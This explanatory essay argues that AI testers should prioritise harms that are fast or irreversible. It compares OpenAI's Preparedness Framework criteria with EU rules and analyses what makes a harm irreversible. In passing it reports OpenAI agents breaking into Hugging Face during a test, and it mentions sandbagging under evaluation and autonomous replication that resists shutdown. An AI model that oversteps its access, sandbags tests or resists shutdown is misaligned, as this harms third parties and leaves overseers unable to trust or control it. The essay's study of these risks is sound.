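# Irreversibility and speed of harm as reasons to test AI systems for some risks first

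## The argument for testing fast and irreversible harms first

Speed and irreversibility of harm are two criteria for choosing which risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to test for before its release. Testers have to choose because a modern AI model can do many things, and so can go wrong in many ways, but they often have only days or weeks to examine it. One approach is to test first for harms that happen too fast to stop or that nobody can repair, and to deal with slower, correctable harms as they appear in use. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track, includes a version of this rule.

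### Testing before release and learning in use

Pre-deployment assessment means testing a model's capabilities and behaviour before its developer releases or uses it. Testers give the model prepared questions and score the answers. They also try to trick it into bypassing its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. When testing for dangerous capabilities, they want to know the most the model can do, so they may use a version that never refuses a request.

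Post-deployment learning means finding and correcting harms by observing a system in use. The evidence comes from monitoring software, complaints, incident reports and outside researchers, and the developer can respond by changing the model, restricting it, withdrawing it or paying compensation. A bad laboratory result normally hurts nobody, whereas the first evidence of a harm in use is often a person who has suffered it. But no laboratory can fully reproduce real customers and their purposes. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that verification should continue after deployment because a single check becomes outdated as the system changes. Every developer therefore needs both laboratory testing and post-deployment learning, and has to decide which harms can be left until after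 deployment.

Slower, reversible harms would not have to wait if testing were plentiful, but it is limited, most obviously by time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators get days rather than weeks with a new model. The evaluation firm Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic. Technical problems take up some of that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists software faults that appear only after a test has run for hours, tight limits on the number of queries, and model updates partway through testing that invalidate earlier results. Some longer arrangements have begun. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people to four months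 inside OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay by another research group. Apollo's team will spend its 24 person-months at one company on one family of questions, about whether models try to subvert the controls on them, which gives some idea of how much work a thorough answer takes.

Experts are scarce too. Specialists curated the 600 questions in a single chemistry test, DualChem, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its makers also have to keep the questions private, because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the US government centre that helped to build the test has no permanent head and a budget of $10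 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

Where the testing happens also matters, because testers who can retrain a model or switch off its safeguards hold knowledge that an attacker would want. Charnock and colleagues look to the document rooms, escorts and staff screening used in other industries, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment. The model may need containing too. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the nested barriers the company has since built, the outermost of which cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Three outside researchers investigated the break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent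 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they also could not query the model involved. Their investigation drew on the same small pool of people as release testing does.

Two invented cases show why the shortage matters more for some harms than for others.

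Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that tells self-employed people to deduct their children's school fees as a business expense. Several thousand people follow the advice when they file their tax returns. An accountant notices the same mistake in three clients' returns and writes to the developer, which corrects the model within a week and emails everyone who asked about school fees. The users file amended returns, and the developer pays the interest and penalties. A test before release would have spared these people an unpleasant month, but the developer was able to cover the financial cost of the mistake.

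Now suppose a different model helps a man with a little laboratory training overcome the obstacles that had defeated him, and he releases a contagious pathogen. The first patients seem to have flu. By the time a hospital identifies the pathogen, infected travellers have reached a dozen countries. Correcting the tax chatbot stopped the harm at its source, but even if the developer switches this model off that same afternoon, the epidemic will continue because the pathogen no longer depends on the model.

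### The argument and what would make it fail

The reasoning that the two cases suggest has four premises.

1. Developers and governments can test for only some of a system's possible harms before release.
2. Some harms, once they begin, are beyond anyone's power to stop or repair in time.
3. Other harms are open to correction after release, at a tolerable cost.
4. Tests before release can detect the capability that leads to the harms in premise 2.

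Therefore testers should look first for the harms that nobody could stop or repair in time.

The argument also assumes that somebody acts on the result. If a developer would release the model whatever the testers found, the test prevents no harm. Test results aren't guaranteed to change a release, but they can. OpenAI, for example, reports holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

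Premise 1 would be false if developers could test cheaply for every risk. Repeating an existing test already costs far less than devising one, and Scale AI has run its DualChem test on roughly 30 models. But people still have to devise the tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) pairs automated tests with expert "deep dives" to confirm that the automated ones measure the right things. The premise would also be weaker if developers were willing to delay releases, and they partly set their own deadlines, as the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Extra months would let a team test for more risks, but someone would still have to decide which to test first, because a biologist testing for help with pathogens can't test for fraud at the same time.

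Premise 2 needs only one real example, so refuting it would require showing that for every harm an AI system might cause, a response exists and can arrive in time. Stockpiled vaccines against every plausible pathogen would help show this. The extreme case is existential risk, which Grey and Segerie (2025) define in *The AI Risk Spectrum* as the risk of a disaster from which humanity never recovers its full potential. They distinguish it from catastrophes from which humanity eventually recovers, such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. They argue that existential risks call for prevention because learning from failure is then impossible by definition. Showing that a given model could cause such a disaster takes separate evidence. The premise does not depend on harms this large, however. The deaths in 1918 were irreversible even though societies recovered, and a developer deciding what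 to test has reason to consider both facts.

The tax case turned out well because an accountant noticed the pattern, the developer still controlled the model, and money could make up for the loss. If any of these conditions is missing for a harm left for later, premise 3 fails for that harm. If nobody had compared returns, the detection lag (the time between the start of a harm and its recognition by someone able to act) might have been years. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticizes OpenAI's version of the rule but agrees that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out of the framework. He doubts that persuasion by AI is such a harm.

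On present evidence, the last of the four premises is the weakest. Charnock and colleagues warn of false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability that exists. They expect more of these when evaluators have little time and can only send questions and read answers. Existing tests can also miss a model that responds properly to a single question but gives harmful information once the user has gradually shifted the context, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight cannot see a serious mistake it made along the way. OpenAI says it is still researching "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under test than in real conditions, making the test results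 unreliable.

If premise 4 fails, testing is the wrong tool for an irreversible harm. The developer still cannot safely wait to learn about the harm after deployment, so it must fall back on safeguards, narrower access or delay. A clean result from a weak test may even do damage if it leads the developer to drop those precautions.

### Why this is not a ranking by severity or probability

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, gives each risk a mean severity out of 5 and a likelihood of catastrophic harm. It rates a competitive race between AI developers at 3.49 and 16.6 per cent, and the risk of people making decisions on false beliefs at 3.44 and 12.8 per cent. Testers could use these figures to start with the most severe or most likely harms, but they could not work out from them how long anyone would have to respond, or whether responding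 would help.

A little algebra shows where the three rankings part company. Write *L* for the damage that a harm does if nobody responds, *p* for the probability that releasing the model brings it about, and *r* for the share of the damage that people can still prevent or make good once the harm has started. A developer who relies entirely on post-deployment learning then faces an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. If a test before release would catch the danger with probability *d*, and the developer acts on the result and so averts the harm, the test saves

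*d* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

Ranking by severity sorts harms by *L*, and ranking by probability sorts them by *p*. The rule for fast and irreversible harms uses the factor 1 − *r*. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that *d* is well above zero.

An invented example compares two faults that a test would catch equally well. A billing system has a 40 per cent chance of overcharging customers by $20 million in total, and refunds would recover 95 per cent of the loss. An AI agent has a 10 per cent chance of wiping a $5 million research archive that has no backup and could not be restored. The billing fault is four times as likely and would cause four times the initial loss, but its expected loss after refunds is $0.4 million (0.4 × 0.05 × 20), compared with $0.5 million for the archive (0.1 × 1 × 5). The archive fault should therefore be tested for first. If the billing fault had a 60 per cent probability,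 its expected loss after refunds would be $0.6 million, and it should be tested for first instead.

So irreversibility raises a harm's priority but doesn't by itself put it first, and anyone who ignored the size of harms would end up testing for permanent but trivial ones. Those who use the criterion avoid this by keeping severity as a separate requirement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is also plausible and severe, and it defines "severe" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Kalkar and colleagues list both severity and reversibility among the considerations that should decide which systems need an independent check, along with the system's autonomy and the vulnerability of the people it affects. The hard part of all such schemes is estimating *r* before the harm has ever happened.

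### Speed and reversibility are independent

Speed and irreversibility both lower *r*, but in different ways, and a harm can have either property without the other. Household examples exist for all four combinations.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A circuit breaker trips and the house goes dark; someone resets it in a minute. | A porcelain bowl slips and shatters on the kitchen floor. |
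| **Slow** | A garden runs wild over two summers; a few weekends of work restore it. | Years of loud concerts destroy part of a musician's hearing. |

The bowl is a clear case for testing first, because only care beforehand helps, and the garden is a clear case for waiting. The breaker and the musician are harder to place. Nobody can react quickly enough to stop a breaker from tripping. This normally doesn't matter, because the repair is so easy, but it matters a great deal if someone in the house depends on an electric ventilator. Early testing for a fast, reversible harm is therefore justified when the damage done before the repair is large. The musician cannot get the lost hearing back, but could have kept the rest of it at any time by wearing earplugs, if somebody had measured the loss early enough. For a slow, irreversible harm like this, the case for testing first depends on how likely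 people are to notice the harm in time.

Published versions of the rule differ on harms that are fast or irreversible but not both. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates urgency, which covers the speed of spread and the time left for intervention, from the scale and reversibility of the consequences. It prioritizes assessment before deployment where urgency is high *and* the consequences are widespread and hard to reverse. Of the household examples, only the bowl fits. OpenAI joins its two terms with "or", so a harm that meets its other requirements can also qualify by being only fast, like the breaker, or only irreversible, like the loss of the musician's hearing.

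## How company frameworks and European rules state the criterion

OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be fast or irreversible. Under the European Union's AI rules, speed and irreversibility are considerations to weigh along with others. The difference matters most for harms that build up slowly and could in principle be remedied.

### The fifth criterion in OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets five criteria for the capabilities that OpenAI follows most closely. The risk must be plausible, with a traceable causal path from the capability to a severe harm. It must be measurable, meaning that evaluators have or can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using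 the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once the outcome occurs, its severe harms are "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible ...".

A risk meets the fifth criterion if people feel the harm immediately or if no feasible remedy exists, so it fails only when the harm is both slow and remediable. Suppose a model helps a company design a cheap solvent that seeps into groundwater and causes cancers twenty years later. This risk meets the criterion if nobody can clean the water or cure the patients. A cyberattack that stops every card payment on a continent for a day also meets it, because the damage starts at once, even though the banks can restore all their records from backups.

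The word "feasible" makes OpenAI's fifth criterion easier to fail than it may look. A harm fails it if a remedy exists, even if nobody uses that remedy. For example, a government could have the legal power to make a company compensate its victims, but never learn that there were any. The harm would then fail the criterion even though nobody would ever repair it. OpenAI's wording doesn't require anyone to show that somebody, like the accountant in the tax case, would notice the harm.

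The phrase "once realized" causes a different difficulty, because whether a risk meets the criterion depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "thousands of people have died", every such harm is immediate, and the criterion excludes nothing. If the outcome is "an attacker has released a pathogen", the deaths come weeks later, and the risk meets the criterion only because no adequate remedy exists. Either way, the months the attacker spent in the laboratory don't count, although the authorities could have intervened then.

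This ambiguity affects one of the three categories that OpenAI tracks. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit cyber operations, and OpenAI associates this level with a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. Each attack may do its damage within minutes, but the total damage could take a year to become severe, and victims could repair much of it. Cybersecurity therefore meets the criterion easily if the outcome is a single attack on a power grid, but much less easily if it is a year of ransomware attacks. The case for the other two categories depends more on the lack of a remedy. OpenAI describes AI self-improvement, a system's ability to speed up AI research, as a "potentially irremediable" risk because capabilities might grow too quickly for anyone to oversee. At the highest level of biological capability, it warns of millions of deaths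 with few societal safeguards available.

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) partly informed its own criteria. Both companies use the heading "instantaneous or irremediable" for OpenAI's fifth criterion and explain it in almost the same words, except that Meta refers to "catastrophic impacts" and OpenAI to "severe harms". Meta has four criteria because it does not list measurability separately. The similar wording evidently leaves companies considerable freedom over what to track, since their lists of risks differ. Meta applied its criteria to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological weapons, and left out self-improvement. Its cybersecurity outcomes include widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams. Banks can often refund fraud victims, and the total loss builds up case by case, so Meta must have interpreted "instantaneous or irremediable"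 quite broadly.

### What a gate does that a weighted factor does not

OpenAI's five criteria work as gates, which a risk must pass to be considered at all, rather than as weighted factors, which only make a risk count for more or less. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a capability as relevant only if it meets all five. OpenAI's own wording is slightly looser, since it promises to track a capability "if" the risk meets the criteria, not "only if". But OpenAI places capabilities that could contribute to severe harm and do not meet the criteria on a second list, the Research Categories, so the effect is much the same.

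OpenAI measures a tracked capability for each new deployment that the framework covers, and it cannot release a model that reaches the High level until it judges the safeguards sufficient. For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries where it can. Some Research Categories still affect releases indirectly. For example, if a model is already at the High level in a tracked capability and OpenAI finds that it can work for long periods without human direction, the framework requires an extra report on safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

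Nuclear weapons show how strict it is to require a risk to meet every criterion. Few harms are faster than a nuclear explosion or harder to repair, yet nuclear and radiological capabilities are only a Research Category. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers such as access to fissile material. The first reason seems to be a failure of measurability, which a risk cannot make up for by fully meeting the fifth criterion. The company still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and tests whether they do, so a risk outside the tracked list may still receive some testing.

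Autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running, would be hard to remedy almost by definition. OpenAI similarly moved it to the Research Categories because the threat models were not yet mature enough, and said that it could qualify later.

A gate also changes the ranking of harms by *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, the expected loss from leaving a harm to post-deployment learning. Suppose a slow harm has a 20 per cent chance of costing $900 billion, 90 per cent of it recoverable. The expected loss after repair is $18 billion (0.2 × 0.1 × 900). A sudden harm with a 1 per cent chance of costing $200 billion, none of it recoverable, has an expected loss of $2 billion (0.01 × 1 × 200). The sudden harm meets the fifth criterion and the slow one does not, although the slow one's expected loss is nine times as large. The slow harm does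 not qualify as irremediable because the $90 billion that remains after repair is below OpenAI's bar for severity, which is hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI still has reasons to keep its gates. Nobody knows the probabilities in such a calculation to within a factor of nine, and a team that has to argue over every conceivable risk will test few of them well. OpenAI says it sets a high bar on severity so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Gates also let outsiders ask which criterion a missing risk failed and dispute the answer, whereas a company that uses a set of factors without publishing their weights can defend almost any list of risks. But a gate has to be in the right place, because a wrong guess about whether a remedy exists can exclude a risk altogether.

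How the criteria combine matters as much as how many there are. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of precaution in environmental law, covers "serious or irreversible damage", so either is enough. OpenAI requires the harm to be severe in every case, and also to be either fast or without a remedy.

### Speed and reversibility in European rules

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to identify these models' "systemic risks", and Appendix 1 describes what to look for.

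The appendix lists two groups of characteristics that describe the nature of a risk. The essential characteristics follow the AI Act's definition of systemic risk: the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the Union's market, and its effects can spread widely along the chain of companies that build on the model. Speed and irreversibility are in the second group, the contributing characteristics. A risk has high velocity if it can materialize quickly, perhaps outpacing any mitigation, and it meets the irreversibility criterion if its consequences are difficult or impossible to reverse. The other four contributing characteristics are whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the number of users, can set off other risks, or allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage.

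The Code does not weight the contributing characteristics or require a minimum number of them. The conditions a risk must meet concern its source and reach, so a slow or reversible risk can be systemic if it reaches enough people. A developer cannot dismiss a risk merely because it is slow and remediable.

Signatories must also assess four specified risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The effect is visible in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, but the newer document defines risk differently. It covers contributions to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's, and doesn't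 require the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. It also includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories the year before. But listing a risk doesn't guarantee a test before release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after deployment may address it better than evaluating the model beforehand.

Article 7 of the AI Act sets out how the European Commission, the Union's executive, can add to the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. A provider of a system for a listed use has to assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The Commission can add a use if it falls within an area the list already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the existing entries do. Article 7(2) lists the factors for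 the Commission to consider, including how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, how far those affected depend on the result, and how vulnerable they are.

One of these factors is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. The Commission has to consider this, but an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A company therefore cannot argue that discrimination by its system matters less because an appeal would put it right. Another factor is whether existing law offers effective redress, and the Commission has to leave out claims for damages when it considers this.

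Under this condition, the reversibility factor counts in favour of adding practically every candidate use, so it can't help the Commission choose between them. The Commission can add a use only because of a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Act does not allow those harms to be treated as easily reversible. The factor does rule out the argument that a use should not be added because its harms are easy to reverse. Speed is not one of the factors.

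### One risk under the three tests

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model that letting agents across Europe will use to rank applicants for rental homes. The model marks down anyone who has recently spent a long time in hospital. Over six years, several million households pay more rent than they should or live far from work, at a total cost of $300 billion. Once somebody notices, the developer can correct the ranking and courts can order compensation.

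Suppose the risk meets OpenAI's first four criteria: the causal path is clear, evaluators could measure the fault by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a hospital stay, the loss is large enough, and no tool available in 2021 could have ranked so many applicants so cheaply. The risk still fails the fifth criterion, because the harm builds up over years and a feasible remedy exists. It would pass if the same loss fell on a single day, even if the developer could repay all of it.

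Under the Code, the slow pace of the harm and the available remedy count against treating the risk as systemic, while its very wide reach and its effect on disabled people's right to equal treatment count in favour. The developer would also have to decide whether the fault is specific to the capabilities of advanced models, since a much simpler program could make the same mistake. Developers might well reach different answers even if they all assessed the risk carefully.

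The criteria in Article 7(2) support adding the use to the high-risk list. The Act already covers access to essential services, and there is a good case that housing is one. Discrimination against disabled people affects a fundamental right, so the Commission could not treat the refusals as easily reversible, whatever the courts might later award. Applicants also depend on the result and have little power over the agent. The Commission would still have to find that the risk is as great as that of uses already on the list.

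| | Role of speed | Role of reversibility | The letting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fifth criterion | Enough to pass | Lack of a remedy is enough to pass | Excluded |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 1 | One contributing characteristic | One contributing characteristic | Open to judgement |
| AI Act, Article 7(2) | None | One factor, with harm to rights never easily reversible | Favours listing |

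The three criteria apply to different decisions. OpenAI's governs the capabilities that one company measures, the Code's governs a developer's assessment of a whole model, and Article 7(2) governs which uses the law regulates more strictly. The law on software for letting property might therefore lead to a test that compares a pair of applications, even though OpenAI's framework never called for one. The World Internet Conference instead sorts risks into four situations.

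### The rewrite that OpenAI has announced

OpenAI's wording may change. After its agents broke into Hugging Face and it found that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. OpenAI introduced the five criteria later, in version 2.

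The 18 August announcement gives no date for the new version and does not mention the criteria. It focuses on safeguards, especially during training. Under version 2, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and only a Critical one also needs them during development. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any release. OpenAI now wants to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across development and deployment. This would change how it protects people from the risks it tracks, but not necessarily which risks it tracks.

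OpenAI still uses the framework. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rates Astra Critical and links to the April 2025 version. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On 18 November OpenAI described further additions to its process, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026, so "instantaneous or irremediable" remains the published test.

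## What makes a harm irreversible

OpenAI's fifth criterion depends partly on whether a harm has a remedy, and the European rules refer to whether its consequences are reversible. Neither idea is easy to define, because in one sense every event is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) imagines a man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can't get the afternoon back, even though he can work tomorrow. If that loss counted as irreversible harm, so would any time wasted on a chatbot, and the term wouldn't help in choosing what to test.

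### A baseline, a period and a cost

The term "irreversible" is useful once its user specifies which earlier state matters, how soon it has to return, and how much anyone would pay to restore it. Sunstein illustrates the first point with a highway that a government builds in May. Nobody can now use the land for anything else that May, but a later government can remove the road. The decision is therefore irreversible if the baseline is the land's other possible uses that month, but not if it is land without a road.

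In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found that about three-quarters of the 91 papers that made substantial use of these terms did not define them. The review also quotes two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Under the older one, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change itself took. The newer one compares the recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead. A forest that burns in a week and grows back in eighty years is irreversibly damaged under the older definition, but under the newer one the answer depends on whether one is planning for the next decade or the next five centuries.

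Two influential climate studies in the review distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. For most harms from AI systems, a horizon of years or decades makes more sense, because victims need repair while they are alive. Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility "relative" when it depends on the horizon, and "categorical" when no return is possible at all, as with extinction.

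Sunstein suggests that reversibility is a continuum, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect. Who would pay also matters. Rebuilding a flooded house for $200,000 is a small expense for a government, but the family that lived there may not be able to afford it.

The word "irreversible" also has different senses in different fields. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and considers what each applies to and whether it only describes a change or also evaluates it. Milk stirred into coffee will not separate again, an eye may never recover its sight, and a company cannot get back what it spent on an advertising campaign. Only the loss of sight is obviously a harm. Buhr and colleagues similarly note that physicists use "irreversible" neutrally, whereas environmental researchers usually apply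 it to changes they consider bad. Anyone who claims that a harm is irreversible therefore has to show both that the change is lasting and that it is for the worse.

### Irreversible, irremediable, irrevocable and costly to undo

A harm is irreversible if restoring the earlier state would be impossible, prohibitively expensive or very slow. It is irremediable if no feasible measure can stop it, repair it or adequately compensate for it. Suppose a removal firm smashes a wardrobe whose maker closed years ago, and the owner is content with $400 in compensation and buys another. Her loss is irreversible because she can't get that wardrobe back, but it isn't irremediable because the money adequately compensates her.

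Under the rules in the previous section, a much larger loss of this kind would be irreversible in the Code of Practice's sense, but it would not be irremediable under OpenAI's criterion if compensation is a feasible remedy. The legal term "irreparable" is closer to "irremediable". Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, says a loss can be irreparable because nothing will restore the earlier state, or because what people can do is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. In the wardrobe case, only the owner can really say whether $400 is enough.

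"Irrevocable" describes an act rather than its results. An act is irrevocable if the person who did it cannot withdraw it. A city can revoke a demolition permit, but that doesn't restore a house that has already been demolished. Similarly, the developer in the epidemic example could switch off its model, but that didn't undo the harm already done. An irrevocable act may also be harmless, like mailing a birthday card.

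A harm is costly to undo, rather than irreversible, if somebody can and will pay for full restoration in time for it to be useful. For example, a burst pipe might ruin the ground floor of a city library, and the insurer might spend $3 million repairing it over eight months. The same damage could be irreversible in practice for a village library with no insurance.

### How much of a loss people can restore

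Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's performance. Reversibility comes in degrees, with irreversibility at the absolute end of the scale. The degree depends on how long the effects last, how much they cost to undo and whether a substitute is acceptable. He argues that once people have settled what counts as a substitute, they can measure how revocable an action is by the cost of undoing it, which changes over time.

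These variables suggest a simple measure. Let *s*(*T*, *C*) be the share of a loss that people can restore within *T* years at a cost of at most *C*. A value of 1 means they can restore everything, and 0 means the harm is irreversible for that period and budget. The cost should include any damage the repair does. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies AI agents' actions by how far people can recover from them, gives the example of someone who restores a saved copy of a file and erases a colleague's later work.

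The measure *s* is narrower than *r* in the formula for ranking harms, because *r* also counts damage that a quick response prevents and losses that compensation covers. For the owner of the wardrobe, *s* is 0 and *r* is about 1.

The following table applies the measure to five invented cases.

| Harm | The loss | Time and cost allowed | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | One person's life | Any | 0 |
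| A theft | $60,000 in savings | 1 year, $3,000 | 0.9 |
| Leaked medical records | The privacy of 10,000 patients' diagnoses | Any | About 0 |
| A lost language | Daily use by 4,000 people | 20 years, $40 million | 0.25 or 0 |
| A dismantled court | 1,500 cases that it would have heard | 5 years, $30 million | 0.8 or 0 |

In the theft, the bank traces and returns $54,000. If an insurer pays the other $6,000, the victim is fully repaid but the insurer has lost money, so anyone using the measure has to decide whose loss it covers. The hospital can persuade a website to remove the leaked records and can issue new insurance numbers, which makes the old ones useless to a thief. But the hospital can't change a patient's diagnosis, make readers forget it or find out who has kept a copy.

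The language has two values because people may disagree about what counts as restoring it. After the last fluent speakers die, teachers use recordings to teach 1,000 children a revived form. If the purpose of a language is to let people talk to one another, this restores a quarter of what was lost. But it restores nothing if the community wanted the language its grandparents spoke, including the jokes and place names that nobody recorded. Verbruggen describes this as a choice between the strict identity of a thing and its function.

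How much of the harm from closing the court can be undone depends on who is in power. Suppose a new parliament reopens the court after three years, and its judges hear 1,200 of the 1,500 cases missed while it was closed. It is too late for the other 300, because the applicant has died or the disputed building is gone. But if the government that closed the court still controls parliament and the police, even $30 million will not reopen it.

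These numbers are easy to produce for invented cases, but many real harms have no obvious unit for measuring the loss. Verbruggen warns that cost–benefit analysis fails in complex decisions where the important trade-offs aren't about money. The measure is still useful because people who disagree about whether a harm is reversible can check whether they are assuming different periods, budgets or substitutes.

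### What prevents repair

The five cases also differ in what prevents repair. A harm is physically irreversible when the person or object harmed no longer exists, as when someone dies or the only manuscript of a poem burns. More money can't restore the manuscript unless somebody copied it beforehand.

Informational irreversibility arises because too many copies exist. *Can You Undo It?* notes that people who read a public message may still know what it said after its author deletes it. Similarly, deleting a model's trained parameters does not remove the copies that strangers have already downloaded. Copying therefore helps prevent the permanent loss of information, such as a poem held in a hundred libraries, but it also makes a diagnosis stored on a hundred computers very hard to make private again. People can sometimes repair the damage without recalling the copies by making the information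 useless, as the hospital did with the insurance numbers.

Political irreversibility occurs when the people who could have reversed a change have lost the power to do so, even if the judges, law books and courtroom still exist. A group that has seized power may lose it again, so this kind of harm need not be permanent, but nobody can say how large *T* would have to be.

One event can combine all three. Suppose a government takes over a province, burns its land register, publishes the names of people who had informed the previous government about smuggling, and abolishes the court that settled property disputes. Of the 10,000 families who lose their farms, 6,000 appear in a partial copy of the register at a foreign university. That copy is enough evidence to return their farms, but without a court, none are returned. A later government that restores the court after twenty years can return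 some of those 6,000 farms, but it will have little evidence of who owned the other 4,000, and the informers' names will still be public.

An action that seems purely digital can lead to any of these situations. *Metis AI* (2026) describes tasks in which someone only types at a keyboard, but the legal, financial, reputational or institutional consequences spread through human systems and cannot be undone. Many financial consequences can be undone, however, since a bank can reverse a mistaken payment. Whether harm to an institution can be undone may depend on who holds power afterwards.

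### Sunstein's two conceptions

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm usually mean one of two things. One is the loss of an option. A government that doesn't yet know how serious a loss would be may have good reason to pay to keep its choices open until it knows more. He thinks this fits climate change best. The other is the loss of something incommensurable, such as a species, which people don't value on the same scale as money or other goods.

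The two can occur separately. A factory owner who buys a specialized machine with little resale value has given up the option of waiting for better information about demand, but has lost nothing unique. A village that knows exactly what will happen when a new reservoir floods its burial ground would learn nothing more by waiting, so it has no such option to lose. But the villagers still lose something they would not regard as equal to any sum of money.

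The loss of an option can justify paying extra for precautions, and in principle an economist could estimate how much. Sunstein says that the idea of incommensurable loss affects how people should think about a decision but does not point to any particular policy. *Irreversible Loss* (2022) also treats keeping options open as one reason to avoid some irreversible losses. It adds that people have reason to care about some goods lasting beyond their own lives, and that they may owe it to future generations to preserve those goods.

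### The objection that compensation reverses most harms

Courts award money for broken legs, ruined reputations and deaths. If money can make up for nearly any loss, few harms are irreversible in a way that should matter to testers, and developers could release their models as long as they carried enough insurance.

This is a good argument about many losses, including the wardrobe and most of the theft. But it shows that those losses have a remedy, not that anyone has restored what was lost. Whether money is an adequate remedy depends on whether the victim regards it as a substitute. Sunstein points out that people who value a friend or an endangered species differently from money still refuse to spend unlimited amounts on either. A court can therefore be right to award a family $2 million for a death even if the payment does not make up for it. In a 1987 case, the US Supreme Court wrote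 that money damages can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury. It didn't explain why, but Sunstein takes the remark as an implicit recognition that some goods are incommensurable with money.

Compensation also has practical limits. A developer with $10 billion in assets and insurance can pay only 2 per cent of a $500 billion loss, and people who die cannot receive compensation. *Can You Undo It?* notes that an action can cause serious harm or affect people before compensation arrives, so the paper does not use reversibility in place of severity or limits on what an agent may do.

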